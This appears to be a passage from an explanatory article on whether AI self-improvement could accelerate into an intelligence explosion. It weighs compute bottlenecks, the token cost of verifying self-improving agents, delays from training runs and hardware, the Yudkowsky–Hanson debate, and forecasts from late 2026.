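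More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so more experiments can run on the same computers. Skeptics respond that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, which keep growing. Forethought answers that software progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for such experiments shrank because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing. This is a good reason to doubt that the need for such large experiments strictly limits progress, though a much larger supply of smaller experiments may have compensated.

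Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58 and no ceiling. But the best models were also growing, so each experiment near their size needed more computing. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra thinking useless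 without more experiments.

Neither result deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the ratio was that far off, or changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

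Software progress may also depend on computing power because some improvements help only large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined efficiency gains of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that the part independent of scale was only about 2.6-fold. If that pattern held on a fixed set of computers, *r* would be only about 0.1. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected to build them. With computing power fixed, they would have reason to look for other improvements, and nobody knows how many they would find.

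### The cost of checking

A self-improvement loop uses part of its computing to test whether changes helped. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this overhead for agents that learn from their work while the underlying language model stays fixed. The agents worked through 105 software-repository tasks and 89 command-line tasks, once with each of two models. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and counted every token used to produce or test an improvement, including improvements the agent rejected.

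Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, test proposed changes by rerunning the agent on earlier tasks. ReasoningBank saves lessons from each task without such tests. The researchers' own simple method has the model revise a short page of notes after failures and adopts the revision without checking it.

| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Share of improvement tokens spent on verification |
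|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | — |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 billion | None |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

In every setting, the three methods that test changes used more tokens on improving the agent than on the tasks. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest versions it already had, and 182 million on the 89 new tasks. On average, simple notes used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens than these methods and were at least as accurate.

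The gaps in accuracy are small enough that some could be due to chance, since one task is worth about one percentage point in each setting. The streams of tasks were also short, and a company that used an improved agent for millions of tasks could spread the cost of verification over many more of them. The result counts against expensive self-improvement on small jobs, but not necessarily against a loop that improves AI research at a large company.

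Verification slows a loop but doesn't necessarily prevent it from accelerating. If tests always take 80 percent of the computing, then AI that needs less computing also reduces the computing needed for tests, and each round can still be shorter than the last. The loop may fail to accelerate if tests get harder as agents improve. A small gain takes more runs to distinguish from luck, and an agent that works on month-long projects needs longer tests than one that fixes bugs. In the growth model, an increase in the computing needed for tests makes β larger and *r* smaller.

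Skipping some tests can save a lot of time. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of self-improving AI, describes ELITE, a system that reads the code of several modified agents and combines their useful parts without first scoring the agents on tasks. ELITE raised an agent's score on a programming benchmark from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3 percent, but they took about 8.8 and 3.2 times as long, respectively. ELITE still checks that its code runs, and the researchers needed an ordinary benchmark to tell that it had worked. Without that final test, a loop could get worse for many rounds before anyone noticed.

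### Waiting for training runs and chips

A loop that changes only a harness can test a new version within hours, but changing the model itself may require a training run that takes months. If every run took three months, a company could complete only four full generations in a year, no matter how quickly its AI researchers had ideas. Eth and Davidson expect that more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. Companies have usually used such gains to train a better model in the same time, so they would have to give up some quality for a faster loop. They could also improve a model between major runs with shorter rounds of additional training.

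New hardware takes even longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, ten doublings would take almost six years. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Electricity could also become a limit, and so could money, especially if a company had to buy computers faster than its revenue grew.

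Hardware offers unusually high returns to research. Eth and Davidson report estimates that the cost of computing halved five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, although factory experience and larger production runs probably account for part of the decline. An AI that could design better chips might therefore create a loop with an *r* well above 1. But each cycle would include months of manufacturing, so the loop could accelerate for years without causing a sudden takeoff.

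These delays matter because much of AI's progress has come from computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that computing power accounts for half of recent progress. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the present pace on a fixed set of computers.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated many of these issues on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to behave differently from ordinary technology. People's brains stay the same when they improve a tool, but an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. He argued that such a loop would probably either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require the returns from improvement to fall within a narrow range.

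In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky also drew on human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet people have far greater technological abilities. He took this as evidence that investments in intelligence do not run into steeply diminishing returns. The comparison is suggestive, but it provides little evidence about how much better an AI would become at designing its successor, because human brains improved through natural selection rather than by redesigning themselves.

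Hanson thought that machines able to do human work might eventually let the world economy double in weeks or months, but he disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Farming and industry had each accelerated growth through many innovations that spread as people copied and traded with one another. He expected AI to depend similarly on much accumulated knowledge, not on one insight into the design of a mind.

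The growth model supports Yudkowsky's point that constant exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, but growth looks fairly steady for values near 1 as well. For any *r* between 0.9 and 1.1, with λ = 1, ten doublings take between 7.7 and 14.5 times as long as the first. Several of the published estimates are close to this range. Developments since 2008 also fit Hanson's picture in some ways, since language models depend on vast amounts of human writing and several companies have built models of similar ability. However, the loop inside those companies was still weak for most of that time, so these developments are only a limited test of Yudkowsky's prediction.

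In 2011, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, but argued that an AI would have to understand its own design before it could start one. If they are right, blind evolutionary search could produce the first such AI, but the explosion would begin only once that AI could use its understanding to redesign itself. Agents like those in AIDE² can read and rewrite their own harness, but neither they nor their developers fully understand the models they run on. Gradient descent has nevertheless improved such models enormously, so progress in general does not seem to require this understanding. Rapid progress may still require it, because an AI that understood its own design could rule out many ideas without testing them.

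### Forecasts in November 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the assessment implies a much larger speedup for researchers than for progress as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Some progress comes from more computing, so AI must have made software improve about two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally, that would take four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also became harder to find during the faster period, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, close to the figure Anthropic's staff reported.

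The conclusion in Cotra's subtitle, that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", depends on the acceleration compounding. By the same arithmetic, doubling the pace again would take at least another four- to ninefold increase in labor. AI companies might achieve that by making their models smarter and running more copies, but a tenfold gain in labor that only doubles the pace of progress also suggests that other inputs strongly limit the loop.

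The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts throughout 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures reported only slightly shorter timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, shortened them much more. All its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

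Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so this forecast and Cotra's are probably not independent. This forecast is also much more aggressive than expert opinion a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 percent.

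The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, on November 13, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Mathematics is a favorable case for AI because a computer can check many proofs. A computer can also check some AI research, such as making a routine run faster, but there is no comparable test for choosing a research direction.

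Ege Erdil, who helped produce the chess estimate of 0.8, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He still saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.
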